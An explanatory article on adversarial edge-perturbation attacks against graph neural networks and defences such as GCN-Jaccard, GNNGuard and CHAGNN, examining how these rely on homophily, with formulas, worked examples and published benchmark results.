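# Robust neighbourhood aggregation in graph neural networks: RobustGCN, ElasticGNN and the assumption of homophily

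## Neighbour averaging, homophily and attacks on edges

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. The nodes might be research papers joined by citations, or social network accounts joined by friendships. To classify a node, the model combines the node's features with those of its neighbours, usually by some form of averaging. This works well when neighbours tend to be alike, but an attacker can add a few false edges to bring dissimilar nodes into the average.

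Robust neighbourhood aggregation methods defend graph neural networks by changing how they average over neighbours. RobustGCN (2019) represents each node as a probability distribution and gives uncertain neighbours less weight. Other methods replace the average with a median, or cut edges between nodes whose features differ. ElasticGNN makes the representations of linked nodes similar but allows some large differences. Most of these methods rely on the assumption that neighbours usually belong to the same class, which is not true in some graphs.

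### Classifying a node from its neighbours

Node classification means predicting a class for each node of a graph when only some nodes have known labels. Methods are usually tested on citation graphs. In one of these, Cora, the 2,708 nodes are papers, the 5,429 edges are citations, and the seven classes are research topics. Each paper also has a feature vector of 1,433 entries that records which words it contains. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave their model the features and citations of every paper, including those in the test set, but the labels of only 20 papers per class, 140 in all.

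That model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, became the standard undefended model in this field. One layer of it computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\, H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right), \quad \text{where } \hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}}.$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ is a matrix whose rows are the nodes' representations (lists of numbers) at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ is the feature matrix $X$. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. Adding the identity matrix, $\tilde{A} = A + I$, gives every node an edge to itself, so the average includes its own representation. Dividing each entry $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$, where $\tilde{d}_i$ is node $i$'s number of neighbours plus one, produces $\hat{A}$, the matrix of averaging weights. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights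 that the model learns in training, which are the same for all nodes. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The formula is easier to read for a single node:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}}\, h_j^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right),$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours. The sum is the aggregation step, in which the network combines the representations of a node's neighbours into one. Each neighbour's weight depends only on the two degrees (numbers of edges) involved. Its features play no part, so a neighbour with wildly different features counts as much as a similar one. A simpler variant gives every term the weight $1/\tilde{d}_i$, which makes the sum a plain mean. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*,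 use that variant in their theoretical analysis.

Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers and ended with a softmax, which turns the final scores into class probabilities:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\text{ReLU}\left(\hat{A}XW^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right).$$

With two layers, the prediction for a node depends on everything within two steps of it.

Averaging over neighbours gives a large gain in accuracy. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) compares GCNs with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), fully connected networks that ignore the edges and read only a node's own features. The two-layer GCN reached an accuracy of 79.8% and the one-layer GCN 70.8%, against 55.9% for the two-layer MLP. The MLP's accuracy is a useful baseline because no change to the edges can affect it. If an attack pushes a graph neural network below this baseline, using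 the graph gives worse accuracy than ignoring it.

### Homophily

The edges help on a citation graph because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called homophily. The homophily ratio $h$ is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class.

Suppose papers A, B and C are about neural networks and papers D and E are about learning theory, with citations A–B, A–C, B–C, D–E and C–D. Four of the five edges join papers of the same class, so $h = 4/5 = 0.8$. Adding two false edges, A–D and B–E, would lower $h$ to $4/7$, or about 0.57.

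To judge whether a value of $h$ is high, one has to know what random wiring would give. If the edges had nothing to do with the classes, and the classes were of equal size, $h$ would be about one divided by the number of classes. A graph with $h$ far above that value is homophilous, and a graph with $h$ far below it is heterophilous. Zhu and colleagues report these figures for five graphs that recur in robustness studies:

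| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | $h$ | $h$ under random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 0.804 | 0.143 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 | 0.802 | 0.333 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 | 0.736 | 0.167 |
| FB100 | 2,032 | 78,733 | 2 | 0.531 | 0.500 |
| Snap Patents | 4,562 | 12,103 | 5 | 0.134 | 0.200 |

The first three are citation graphs. FB100 is a graph of Facebook friendships, and Snap Patents is a graph of citations between patents. The node counts for Cora and Citeseer are lower than Kipf and Welling's because versions of these graphs vary, and many robustness studies keep only the largest connected part. The Snap Patents row is for a small sample that Zhu and colleagues drew from a much larger graph.

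FB100 shows why the last column matters. Its ratio of 0.531 would be strong homophily in a graph with seven classes, but with two classes it is barely above chance, so knowing a friend's class barely helps predict a user's own. Snap Patents has a ratio below chance. Other heterophilous graphs, such as Squirrel and Chameleon, appear in more recent benchmarks.

The ratio is also an average over the whole graph, so it hides variation between different parts of it. The unaltered Cora graph has $h = 0.804$, so about one edge in five, or roughly 990 edges, joins papers from different classes.

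Older methods relied on homophily explicitly. They trained a classifier $f$ with an extra penalty, the sum over all edges of $\|f(X_i) - f(X_j)\|^2$, which grows when linked nodes receive different outputs. Kipf and Welling dropped the penalty, objecting that it assumes linked nodes share a label when an edge may carry other information. Their layer still has a similar effect, since averaging over neighbours makes linked nodes more alike whatever their classes. This is called graph smoothing, and several of the defences are best understood as changes to the penalty behind it.

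### What an attacker can do

Graphs often come from settings where people have reasons to cheat. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, give the examples of spammers in social networks and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews. Because of neighbour averaging, a fraudster might also hijack some accounts to change how a model classifies another account that the fraudster does not control. Zügner and colleagues distinguish a direct attack, which changes the target node's own edges or features, from an influencer attack, which changes only those of other nodes.

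Most attacks are versions of one optimisation problem, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph*, state in general form. For changes to edges it comes down to

$$\max_{A'} \sum_{t \in T} \mathcal{L}\left(f_{\theta^*}(A', X),\, y_t\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta.$$

The attacker looks for an altered adjacency matrix $A'$ that maximises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ of the model $f$, with trained weights $\theta^*$, on a set of nodes $T$ with true classes $y_t$. The budget $\Delta$ limits how many edges the attacker may add or remove. In a targeted attack, $T$ is a chosen node, and the budget is typically a few edges or as many as the node already has. In an untargeted attack, $T$ covers the test nodes in general, and the budget is a share of the graph's edges, often 5% to 20%.

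In an evasion attack, the model learns its weights $\theta^*$ from the clean graph, and the attacker alters the graph afterwards. In a poisoning attack, the model learns them from a graph the attacker has already altered. Zügner and colleagues regard poisoning as the more realistic case for node classification, because the model trains on the same graph on which it makes predictions.

Altering a graph before training can do much more damage than altering it afterwards. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) altered 25% of the edges of Cora-ML, a citation graph related to Cora. Weights trained on the clean graph still gave 83% accuracy on the altered graph, compared with 85% on the clean one. Weights trained on the altered graph gave only 52%, even on the clean graph, so almost all of the damage was in what the model had learned. This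 result applies to an attack designed to disrupt training. Attacks on single nodes also work well as evasion, where the graph is altered only after training.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights. A gray-box attacker, as Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, has the training data and labels but not the model. This attacker trains a substitute model, called a surrogate, chooses edges that fool it, and relies on the same edges fooling the real model. The surrogate is usually an undefended GCN or something close to it, so the attack is a weak test of a defence because the attacker chose the edges without regard to that defence. An adaptive attack optimises the changes against the defended model itself.

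### The attacks by name

Tests of the defences often use the same few attacks. Nettack, the targeted attack of Zügner and colleagues, changes edges or features one at a time, each time choosing the change that most favours a wrong class for the target in a GCN without the nonlinear step. It rejects any change that would noticeably alter the graph's degree distribution. The fast gradient attack (FGA), from *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018), trains an ordinary GCN and repeatedly adds or removes the edge for which the target's loss has the largest gradient. SGA, from *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020), follows the gradients of a simplified GCN on a small subgraph around the target, which made it up to 1,976 times as fast as Nettack in direct attacks on Pubmed.

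The others began as untargeted attacks. Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann, treats the graph as a hyperparameter (a setting fixed before training) and differentiates through the training run to find the edge whose change most harms the trained model. PGD, or projected gradient descent, gives every possible edge change a value between 0 and 1, improves these values by gradient steps while keeping their sum within the budget, and then uses them as probabilities to sample the actual changes. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for graphs. PR-BCD, from *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), does much the same with a random block of possible edges at a time, keeping the promising ones and resampling the rest.

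PR-BCD uses blocks to save memory. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes that an attacker could connect or disconnect, and Pubmed has about 194 million. Geisler and colleagues estimate that an attack tracking every pair on Pubmed needs around 20 gigabytes of memory, whereas PR-BCD let them run untargeted attacks on a graph of 2.5 million nodes.

They also found that many earlier untargeted attacks wasted their budget of edge changes on nodes that the model already misclassified, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps increasing as wrong predictions become more wrong. A loss that concentrates on nodes near the decision boundary could double the strength of the attack. Robustness figures from before this work may therefore be too high.

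An undefended GCN suffers badly under all of these. Zhu and colleagues let Nettack poison Cora with a budget equal to each target's degree, and the GCN's accuracy on the target nodes fell from 82.8% to 18.3%. Smaller budgets also work. Ngo and colleagues allowed a single changed edge per target, and six published attacks produced misclassification rates between 26% and 33% on Cora. (The misclassification rate is the share of attacked nodes, all classified correctly beforehand, that the model then gets wrong.)

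Untargeted attacks harm each node less than targeted attacks do, but they affect the whole graph. With 5% of the edges altered, Metattack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML from 83.4% to 75.5%. Altering the same share of edges in Citeseer lowered it from 71.5% to 65.4%, below the accuracy of a simple classifier that ignored the edges.

Zügner and Günnemann found that 71.4% of Metattack's edge changes on Cora-ML were new edges between nodes of different classes. Zhu and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that effective attacks on homophilous graphs must lower homophily. But random changes of this kind do far less harm. With the same budget, a baseline that had access to every true label, and randomly connected nodes of different classes or disconnected nodes of the same class, only lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 82.0%. The harm therefore also depends on which particular edges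 are changed, and Zügner and Günnemann could not explain what makes some more harmful than others.

### One node under attack

A single number per node is enough to show how false edges act on the average. Take a node with the value 0 and four genuine neighbours that also have the value 0. An attacker adds edges to $k$ further nodes with the value 10. The plain mean, including the node itself, is then

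$$\frac{10k}{5+k}.$$

The mean is 1.67 with one attacking neighbour, 3.75 with three, and 5 with five, which is halfway between the two groups. If the classifier assigned every mean above 3 to the other class, three attacking neighbours would change the prediction, but one would not.

An attacker who can only change edges has to link the target to existing nodes, so the value 10 stands for the typical representation of some other class. If the attacker could also set the value, they could move the mean any distance with a single neighbour.

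One attacking neighbour moves the mean much less when a node has many genuine neighbours. With forty instead of four, the mean moves only to $10/42$, or 0.24. Ngo and colleagues' results on real graphs fit this, since undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets.

The GCN's weights also depend on the degree of the attacking neighbour. If the target has four genuine neighbours and one attacking neighbour, then $\tilde{d}_i = 6$. If the attacking node had only one edge before the attack, then $\tilde{d}_j = 3$ and its weight is $1/\sqrt{18}$, or 0.24, which moves the target to 2.36. If it had fifty edges before, its weight is $1/\sqrt{312}$, or 0.06, and the target moves only to 0.57. An attacker should therefore prefer neighbours with few edges, and Zhu and colleagues found that Nettack tends to choose them.

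Later sections return to this node and replace the mean with each defence in turn. At $k = 1$, five values agree and one does not, but the values alone don't show that the 10 is false. It could equally come from one of Cora's 990 or so genuine citations between topics, in which case ignoring it would discard real information. On a graph like Snap Patents, most neighbours belong to another class, so a neighbour with a different value is normal. The defences differ in how they try to tell a hostile neighbour from one that is merely different.

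## How attacks change homophily, and defences that cut edges between unlike nodes

On a homophilous graph, a defence can assume that an edge between nodes of different classes is more likely to be false than an edge within a class. Zhu and colleagues supported this assumption by proving, in a simplified setting, that every harmful change to a single edge makes a homophilous graph less homophilous. On heterophilous graphs, a harmful change can raise or lower homophily, depending on how many neighbours the two nodes have.

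Two well-known defences, GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard, remove or weaken edges between nodes whose features have little in common, on the suspicion that an attacker added those edges. They compare features because the classes of most nodes are unknown.

### The effect of a single edge

The simplified graph has $C$ classes, and each node has $d$ neighbours. A share $h$ of these neighbours have the node's own class, and the others divide evenly among the remaining $C-1$ classes. The features of a node $v$ with class $y_v$ are

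$$x_v = p \cdot \text{onehot}(y_v) + \frac{1-p}{C}\cdot \mathbf{1},$$

where $\text{onehot}(y_v)$ is a vector with a 1 in the position of the class and 0 elsewhere, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. A larger $p$ means that the features reveal the class more clearly.

The model is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function, $Z = \bar{A}^2 X W$, where multiplying by $\bar{A}$ replaces each node's row with the plain mean over the node and its neighbours. The model learns $W$ from the clean graph, and the attacker then changes one edge, so this is an evasion attack. The attacker wants to increase the loss

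$$\mathcal{L}_{atk} = -\left(z_{v,y_v} - \max_{y \neq y_v} z_{v,y}\right),$$

which is the gap between the highest score for a wrong class and the score for the true class. In this setting the trained model fits the clean graph perfectly, so the loss starts at $-1$. The model misclassifies the target once the loss is above zero.

Zhu and colleagues call the node at the other end of the changed edge the gambit. Let $d_a$ be its number of neighbours. If the attacker adds an edge between the target and the gambit, the target's two-step average takes in the gambit's features and those of the gambit's neighbours. Whether this pulls the target towards the gambit's class depends on the sign of one expression in their proof, which rearranges to

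$$S = \frac{1}{d+1} + \frac{1}{d_a+1}\left(1 + d_a\,\frac{hC-1}{C-1}\right).$$

The first term arises because the target averages in the gambit's features in the first layer and keeps part of them in the second. The second term is the gambit's own first-layer average, which the target receives in the second layer. Inside the brackets, the 1 represents the gambit's own features and the rest represents those of its $d_a$ neighbours. The fraction $(hC-1)/(C-1)$ measures how much more often than chance neighbours share the gambit's class. It is 1 if they all do, 0 under random wiring, and negative if same-class neighbours are rarer than chance.

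If $S$ is positive, a new neighbour pulls the target towards that neighbour's class, so the attacker gains by adding an edge to a node of another class or removing an edge to a node of the same class. Both changes lower homophily. If $S$ is negative, these effects reverse, and the harmful changes raise homophily.

When $h \geq 1/C$, nothing in $S$ can be negative. This gives the main part of Theorem 1, that on a homophilous graph a single change increases the attack loss only if it lowers homophily. The theorem also states that changing one of the target's own edges does more harm than changing an edge one step further away.

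The converse is false. As the random baseline on Cora-ML showed, many changes that lower homophily do little damage.

### When raising homophily does the damage

On a heterophilous graph, most of the gambit's neighbours belong to other classes, so they pull the target away from the gambit's class, while the gambit's own features pull the target towards it. If the model classifies the gambit correctly, Theorem 2 establishes which effect is stronger.

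If the target has few neighbours, $d \leq C-2$, then $S$ is positive for every $h$, and only changes that lower homophily do harm. The same is true for a target with more neighbours if the gambit has fewer than

$$d_1 = \frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2}$$

neighbours. Only when both nodes have enough neighbours can the direction reverse, and then only if $h$ is below

$$h_1 = \frac{d_a(d-C+2)-(d+2)(C-1)}{(d+1)\,C\,d_a},$$

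which is always less than $1/C$.

Take five classes and ten neighbours at both ends. The gambit needs at least $d_1 = 48/7 \approx 6.9$ neighbours, and it has ten. The second threshold is

$$h_1 = \frac{10 \times 7 - 12 \times 4}{11 \times 5 \times 10} = \frac{22}{550} = 0.04.$$

Attacks that raise homophily are therefore the effective ones only if $h$ is below 0.04. Random wiring would give 0.2, or two same-class neighbours out of ten. The direction reverses only if nodes have fewer than 0.4 such neighbours on average. (The theorem leaves out one value of $h$, 0.12 in this example, at which the two-step average contains no information about a node's class and the model can learn nothing.)

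Real heterophilous graphs are rarely this extreme. For five classes and equal degrees, the threshold simplifies to $h_1 = (d-8)/(5d)$. Snap Patents has five classes and $h = 0.134$, so both nodes would need at least 25 neighbours for the direction to reverse, but the sampled graph averages about five edges per node. An attacker can also choose the gambit. If the target has ten neighbours, lowering homophily is the effective attack for any gambit with six or fewer neighbours, whatever $h$ is.

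### What Nettack does on real graphs

The theorems describe a linear model with simplified features, so Zhu and colleagues checked them against Nettack on five real graphs. They let Nettack change one edge per target and kept the successful attacks on nodes that a GCN had classified correctly. They counted how many of these attacks lowered homophily, using first the true classes and then the classes that a GCN predicted on the clean graph.

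| Graph | Effective attacks | Edge additions | Lowered homophily, true classes | Lowered homophily, predicted classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 150 | 99.33% | 100% | 100% |
| Pubmed | 153 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 121 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 112 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Snap Patents | 51 | 100% | 64.71% | 100% |

On the three citation graphs, every effective attack added an edge between nodes of different classes, except one on Cora, which removed an edge. This matches Theorem 1, even though a real GCN has a nonlinear layer and real features are messy.

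On FB100 and Snap Patents, harmful edges always joined nodes of different classes when the GCN had classified the gambit correctly, which is the only case Theorem 2 covers. Half of the harmful edges on FB100 joined two nodes of the same true class, but in these cases the GCN had misclassified the gambit. A misclassified gambit affects the target as if it belonged to the class the GCN assigns to it. Such gambits are common on these graphs, because an unattacked GCN classifies only about 54% of test nodes correctly on FB100 and 27% on Snap Patents.

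The gambit nodes' degrees also fit the theorem. On FB100 and Snap Patents, almost all of these nodes had one or two edges and none had more than five, so Nettack's attacks fell within the range where lowering homophily is effective.

Nearly all the harmful changes in the table are added edges, which a defender can undo by removing edges. On the citation graphs, every false edge joins nodes of different classes, so a defender who knew the classes could remove all the false edges by cutting every edge between classes. On Cora, this would also remove about one in five genuine edges. The defender doesn't know the classes, so must use other information to decide which edges to cut.

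### GCN-Jaccard

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) first took the Cora-ML node that a GCN had classified correctly with the most confidence and used Nettack to poison the graph around it. The retrained GCN gave the node a wrong class with confidence 0.998. They then trained a GCN on the same poisoned graph, changing only that it could learn a weight for each edge, and it gave the right class with confidence 0.912.

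Wu and colleagues plotted the learned weights and found that most of the low-weight edges joined the target to papers that shared no words with it. The attack had added all of these edges. They concluded that they could skip learning the weights, which adds parameters, and delete such edges before training.

To measure overlap they used the Jaccard similarity. For nodes $u$ and $v$ whose features record which words a paper contains,

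$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}},$$

where $M_{11}$ is the number of words in both papers, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count the words in only one of them. Words in neither paper don't count. GCN-Jaccard computes this for every edge, removes the edges whose similarity is at or below a threshold, and trains an ordinary GCN on what is left. In the experiments the threshold was zero, so the method removed only edges between papers with no word in common.

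Suppose two papers contain 10 words each and share 3. Then $J = 3/(7+7+3) = 0.18$. If they share one word, $J = 1/19 = 0.05$, and if they share none, $J = 0$. Similarities as low as 0.18 are normal for papers on the same topic. In one of the paper's examples, Nettack attacked a node with three neighbours. It removed the edge to a neighbour whose similarity to the target was 0.113, which counted as a close match, and added edges to two papers that had no words in common with the target.

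The defence barely changed accuracy on clean graphs, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer, although these averages leave out training runs that ended below 75% and 65% respectively. For the attack test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 nodes per graph: the 10 that the GCN classified with the highest scores, the 10 with the lowest, and 20 at random. They attacked each node with Nettack and three gradient-based methods, including their own IG-JSMA, and retrained the model each time.

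| Attack | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora-ML, GCN-Jaccard | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GCN-Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.5% | 62.5% | 2.5% | 82.5% |
| JSMA | 0% | 77.5% | 5% | 77.5% |
| Nettack | 2.5% | 60% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| IG-JSMA | 0% | 75% | 2.5% | 80% |

The table gives accuracy on the 40 attacked nodes. Each node is worth 2.5 points, so differences of a few points between attacks mean little. The gap between the defended and undefended models is far larger. But all four attacks chose their edges without regard to the defence, so nothing steered them towards false neighbours that shared a word or two with the target.

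### GNNGuard

GCN-Jaccard either keeps or removes each edge, in a single step based on the raw features. *GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) instead gives each edge a weight, which it recomputes in every layer from that layer's representations. It can be added to most graph neural networks because it only changes how much each neighbour counts.

In layer $k$, GNNGuard first computes the cosine similarity of every pair of linked nodes:

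$$s_{uv}^k = \frac{h_u^k \cdot h_v^k}{\|h_u^k\|\,\|h_v^k\|}.$$

It then turns the similarities into importance weights that add up to 1 for each node:

$$\alpha_{uv}^k = \frac{s_{uv}^k}{\sum_{w \in N(u)} s_{uw}^k}\cdot\frac{\hat{N}_u^k}{\hat{N}_u^k+1} \ \text{ for } v \neq u, \qquad \alpha_{uu}^k = \frac{1}{\hat{N}_u^k+1}.$$

Here $\hat{N}_u^k$ is the number of neighbours whose similarity to $u$ is not zero. Node $u$ gets the same weight as in a plain mean over itself and these neighbours, and the neighbours share the rest in proportion to their similarity to $u$.

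GNNGuard then prunes edges. The weight of $v$ for $u$ usually differs from the weight of $u$ for $v$, because each node normalises over its own neighbourhood, so GNNGuard uses both. It passes the pair $[\alpha_{uv}^k, \alpha_{vu}^k]$ through a small learned function with output between 0 and 1, and sets the weight to zero if the output is below a threshold $P_0$, which was 0.5 in the experiments. The resulting weight is $\hat{\alpha}_{uv}^k$.

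Pruning many edges in one layer can make training unstable, so the last step keeps some memory of the layer before:

$$\omega_{uv}^k = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\alpha}_{uv}^k.$$

The model learns $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, and uses no memory in the first layer. It multiplies each neighbour's representation by its final weight $\omega_{uv}^k$ and adds up the results.

The node from the previous section shows the difference between the two defences. It has the value 0, four genuine neighbours with the value 0, and $k$ attacking neighbours with the value 10. In this example every node also has 10 words, and the target shares three of them with each genuine neighbour and one with each attacker. Because every node has the same number of words, the cosine similarity is the share of words in common, which is 0.3 for the genuine neighbours and 0.1 for the attackers. With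 one attacker, the similarities add up to 1.3, and the attacker's weight is $(0.1/1.3)\times(5/6) = 0.064$. The target moves to 0.64 before any pruning.

| Attacking neighbours | Plain mean | GCN-Jaccard, threshold 0 | GNNGuard weights, no pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.65 |

GCN-Jaccard has no effect on a false neighbour that shares even one word with the target. GNNGuard reduces the influence of false neighbours but doesn't remove them. If the classifier assigns any value above 3 to the other class, the attacker needs six false neighbours instead of three. If the false neighbours shared no words with the target, both defences would give exactly 0.

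The weights are relative, so their effect is limited without pruning. If a node's neighbours are all equally unlike it, they get equal weights, and the result is the plain mean.

### GNNGuard's results

Zhang and Zitnik tested the method on Cora, Citeseer, a sample of 31,971 papers from the citation graph ogbn-arxiv, and a graph of interacting proteins with disease labels. For the targeted tests, they used Nettack to attack 40 correctly classified nodes per graph, with a budget equal to each node's degree, and retrained the model on the poisoned graph. The table gives their results with a GCN as the underlying model. GNN-SVD, a rival defence, replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation that drops much of its fine detail.

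| Graph | Undefended | GCN-Jaccard | RobustGCN | GNN-SVD | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 25.0% | 52.5% | 21.5% | 47.5% | 70.5% |
| Citeseer | 17.5% | 43.5% | 23.0% | 61.5% | 72.0% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 23.5% | 30.5% | 24.5% | 37.0% | 42.5% |
| Proteins | 21.5% | 34.0% | 31.5% | 39.5% | 43.0% |

GNNGuard came first on all four graphs, and also with the four other network designs tested. But it still misclassified about three in ten of the targeted nodes on Cora, and more than half on ogbn-arxiv. The model had classified all of these nodes correctly before the attack, so its accuracy on them had been 100%. The GNNGuard paper overstates the result when it describes the defence as restoring accuracy to about the level before the attack, because its figures without an attack, such as 82.6% on Cora, are for the whole test set.

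GNNGuard also helped against attacks on the whole graph, but the gains were smaller. Metattack with a budget of 20% of the edges lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 82.6% to 57.8%. GNNGuard raised it to 71.4%, ahead of GCN-Jaccard at 68.4%. At a budget of 5%, GNNGuard made little difference, reaching 77.6% against 77.1% for the undefended GCN, but at 25% it raised accuracy by almost 20 points. On ogbn-arxiv under the 20% attack, GNNGuard reached only 44.4%, compared with 41.0% without a defence and 66.7% on the clean graph. Zhang and Zitnik count GNNGuard as the best defence in 19 of 20 untargeted comparisons, although another defence scored higher in three of those in their full table.

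The GNNGuard paper tested the defence with pruning and memory removed one at a time. Under Nettack on ogbn-arxiv, a GCN with GNNGuard scored 35.0% without pruning, 40.5% without memory, and 42.5% with both, so pruning contributed more than memory. On clean graphs, adding GNNGuard lowered the score by at most 1.4 points.

One example is a paper on a network design called TreeP, which had four citations in the graph. A model trained on the clean graph correctly classified the paper as internet technology, with a confidence of 0.536. Nettack then added four false citations to papers on artificial intelligence, and the retrained model classified the paper as artificial intelligence. With GNNGuard, the model trained on the same poisoned graph classified it correctly, with a confidence of 0.489.

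The released code computes the importance weights differently from the published formula, so anyone reproducing these results has to choose between them. Zhu and colleagues, who found the discrepancy, tested both versions, and the accuracies were mostly within two points of each other.

### Feature similarity as a stand-in for class

Both defences assume that genuine edges mostly join nodes of the same class, and that nodes of the same class have more similar features than nodes of different classes. If both assumptions hold, the attacker probably added any edge between dissimilar nodes. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

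On a homophilous graph, two linked papers on the same topic may have no words in common, especially if their word lists are short, and GCN-Jaccard then cuts a genuine edge. Wu and colleagues found few such edges and little harm from removing them. A higher threshold would catch more false edges, but the earlier example, with its close match at 0.113, suggests there is little room between zero and the similarities of genuine neighbours. Two papers on different topics may also share many words. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for such papers, and a NeurIPS reviewer of *GNNGuard* (2020) objected that the experiments included no attacker of this kind.

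Some graphs have no node features. Wu and colleagues also ran their attacks on one of these, Polblogs, a graph of links between political blogs, and gave each blog an identity vector, with a single 1 in a position unique to that blog. Any two blogs then have a Jaccard similarity of zero, so the defence would delete every edge. They left Polblogs out of the defence experiments.

Better features don't help these defences when class differences don't separate attack edges from genuine ones. On FB100, about 47% of genuine edges join different classes, and on Snap Patents about 87% do. A defender who knew every true class and cut all edges between classes would lose these genuine edges. On FB100 the defender would also miss half of Nettack's effective edges, because those join nodes of the same true class. Unsurprisingly, GNNGuard classified fewer than 1% of Nettack's targets correctly when Zhu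 and colleagues tested it on FB100.

Zhang and Zitnik recognised this limit and proposed replacing feature similarity with a measure that suits the graph. They built a synthetic graph of 1,000 nodes by attaching small house-shaped patterns to a cycle, and defined each node's class by its position in the pattern, such as the roof of a house, so linked nodes often have different classes. They described each node by 73 counts of the small patterns around it, and GNNGuard compared these counts. Under Nettack, a GCN scored 38.5% undefended and 71.5% with this version of GNNGuard, against 83.4% on the clean graph.

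The result is real but narrow, since the classes in this graph are structural positions and the similarity measure describes those same positions. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *GNNGuard* (2020), the reviewers' main concern was that the method works only under homophily. The meta-review describes structural similarity as "still some sort of assumption on the graph". A user would have to know beforehand which kind of similarity connected nodes tend to share.

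### Comparing neighbourhoods or predictions instead

*Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (Zhu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) studies attacked edges on heterophilous graphs. Attacks raised the homophily ratio on Squirrel, whereas they lower it on Cora. On Chameleon, the cosine similarity between the two nodes' own features had almost the same distribution for genuine edges as for edges added by two attacks, Metattack and MinMax, so no threshold on it could separate the two groups.

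The similarity of the neighbours' features did separate the false edges from the real ones. They replaced $X$ with $AX$, which sums the features of each node's neighbours, and $A^2X$, which does the same over two steps. The false edges tended to join nodes that had similar features but quite different neighbours. They give a reason in a theorem for a linear model: the change in the attack loss is larger when the neighbour-averaged features of the two nodes are less similar, whatever the homophily of the graph. After five or ten steps of averaging, however, all the nodes look alike and the false edges no longer stand out.

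A defender computes $AX$ from the attacked graph, so a false edge between $u$ and $v$ adds each node's features to the other's neighbourhood sum. The attacker therefore influences the quantity meant to expose the edge. The effect is small for nodes with many neighbours and larger for nodes with few, which are also easier to attack.

A defence can also compare the predicted classes of an edge's two ends. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Graph Adversarial Attack via Cooperative Homophilous Augmentation*, argue that raw features ignore the neighbourhood and so give a biased estimate of which edges join different classes. Their method, CHAGNN, defends against attackers who add new nodes to a graph. It trains a GCN on the poisoned graph and removes a fixed share of the edges whose ends have different predicted classes. It then continues training on the pruned graph and repeats the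 cycle a few times.

CHAGNN takes into account how strongly the model's predictions for two linked nodes disagree. Suppose there are two classes and the model assigns probabilities $[0.99, 0.01]$ to node $u$, $[0.49, 0.51]$ to $v$ and $[0.01, 0.99]$ to $w$. The predicted class of $u$ differs from those of both $v$ and $w$, but the model is nearly undecided about $v$. CHAGNN measures the disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions that ranges from 0 to 1 when computed with base-2 logarithms. The divergence is 0.29 between $u$ and $v$ and 0.92 between $u$ and $w$. CHAGNN randomly samples the edges to remove, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the divergence, so it is about 1.9 times as likely to pick the edge between $u$ and $w$ as the edge between $u$ and $v$.

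The paper proves, in much the same stylised setting as Theorems 1 and 2, that cutting edges in this way helps more than it hurts on average. Many of the cut edges can still be harmless. Suppose a graph has two classes and $h = 0.8$, and the model classifies each node correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Out of every 100 edges, 80 join nodes of the same class, and the model gives different classes to the two ends of 32% of these, or 25.6 edges. It also gives different classes to the ends of 68% of the other 20, or 13.6 edges. Nearly two-thirds of the edges the defence would cut are then harmless. A real GCN should do better, because it averages linked nodes together and its errors on them tend to agree. But this averaging can also hide a false edge if it has already pulled the target into the wrong class.

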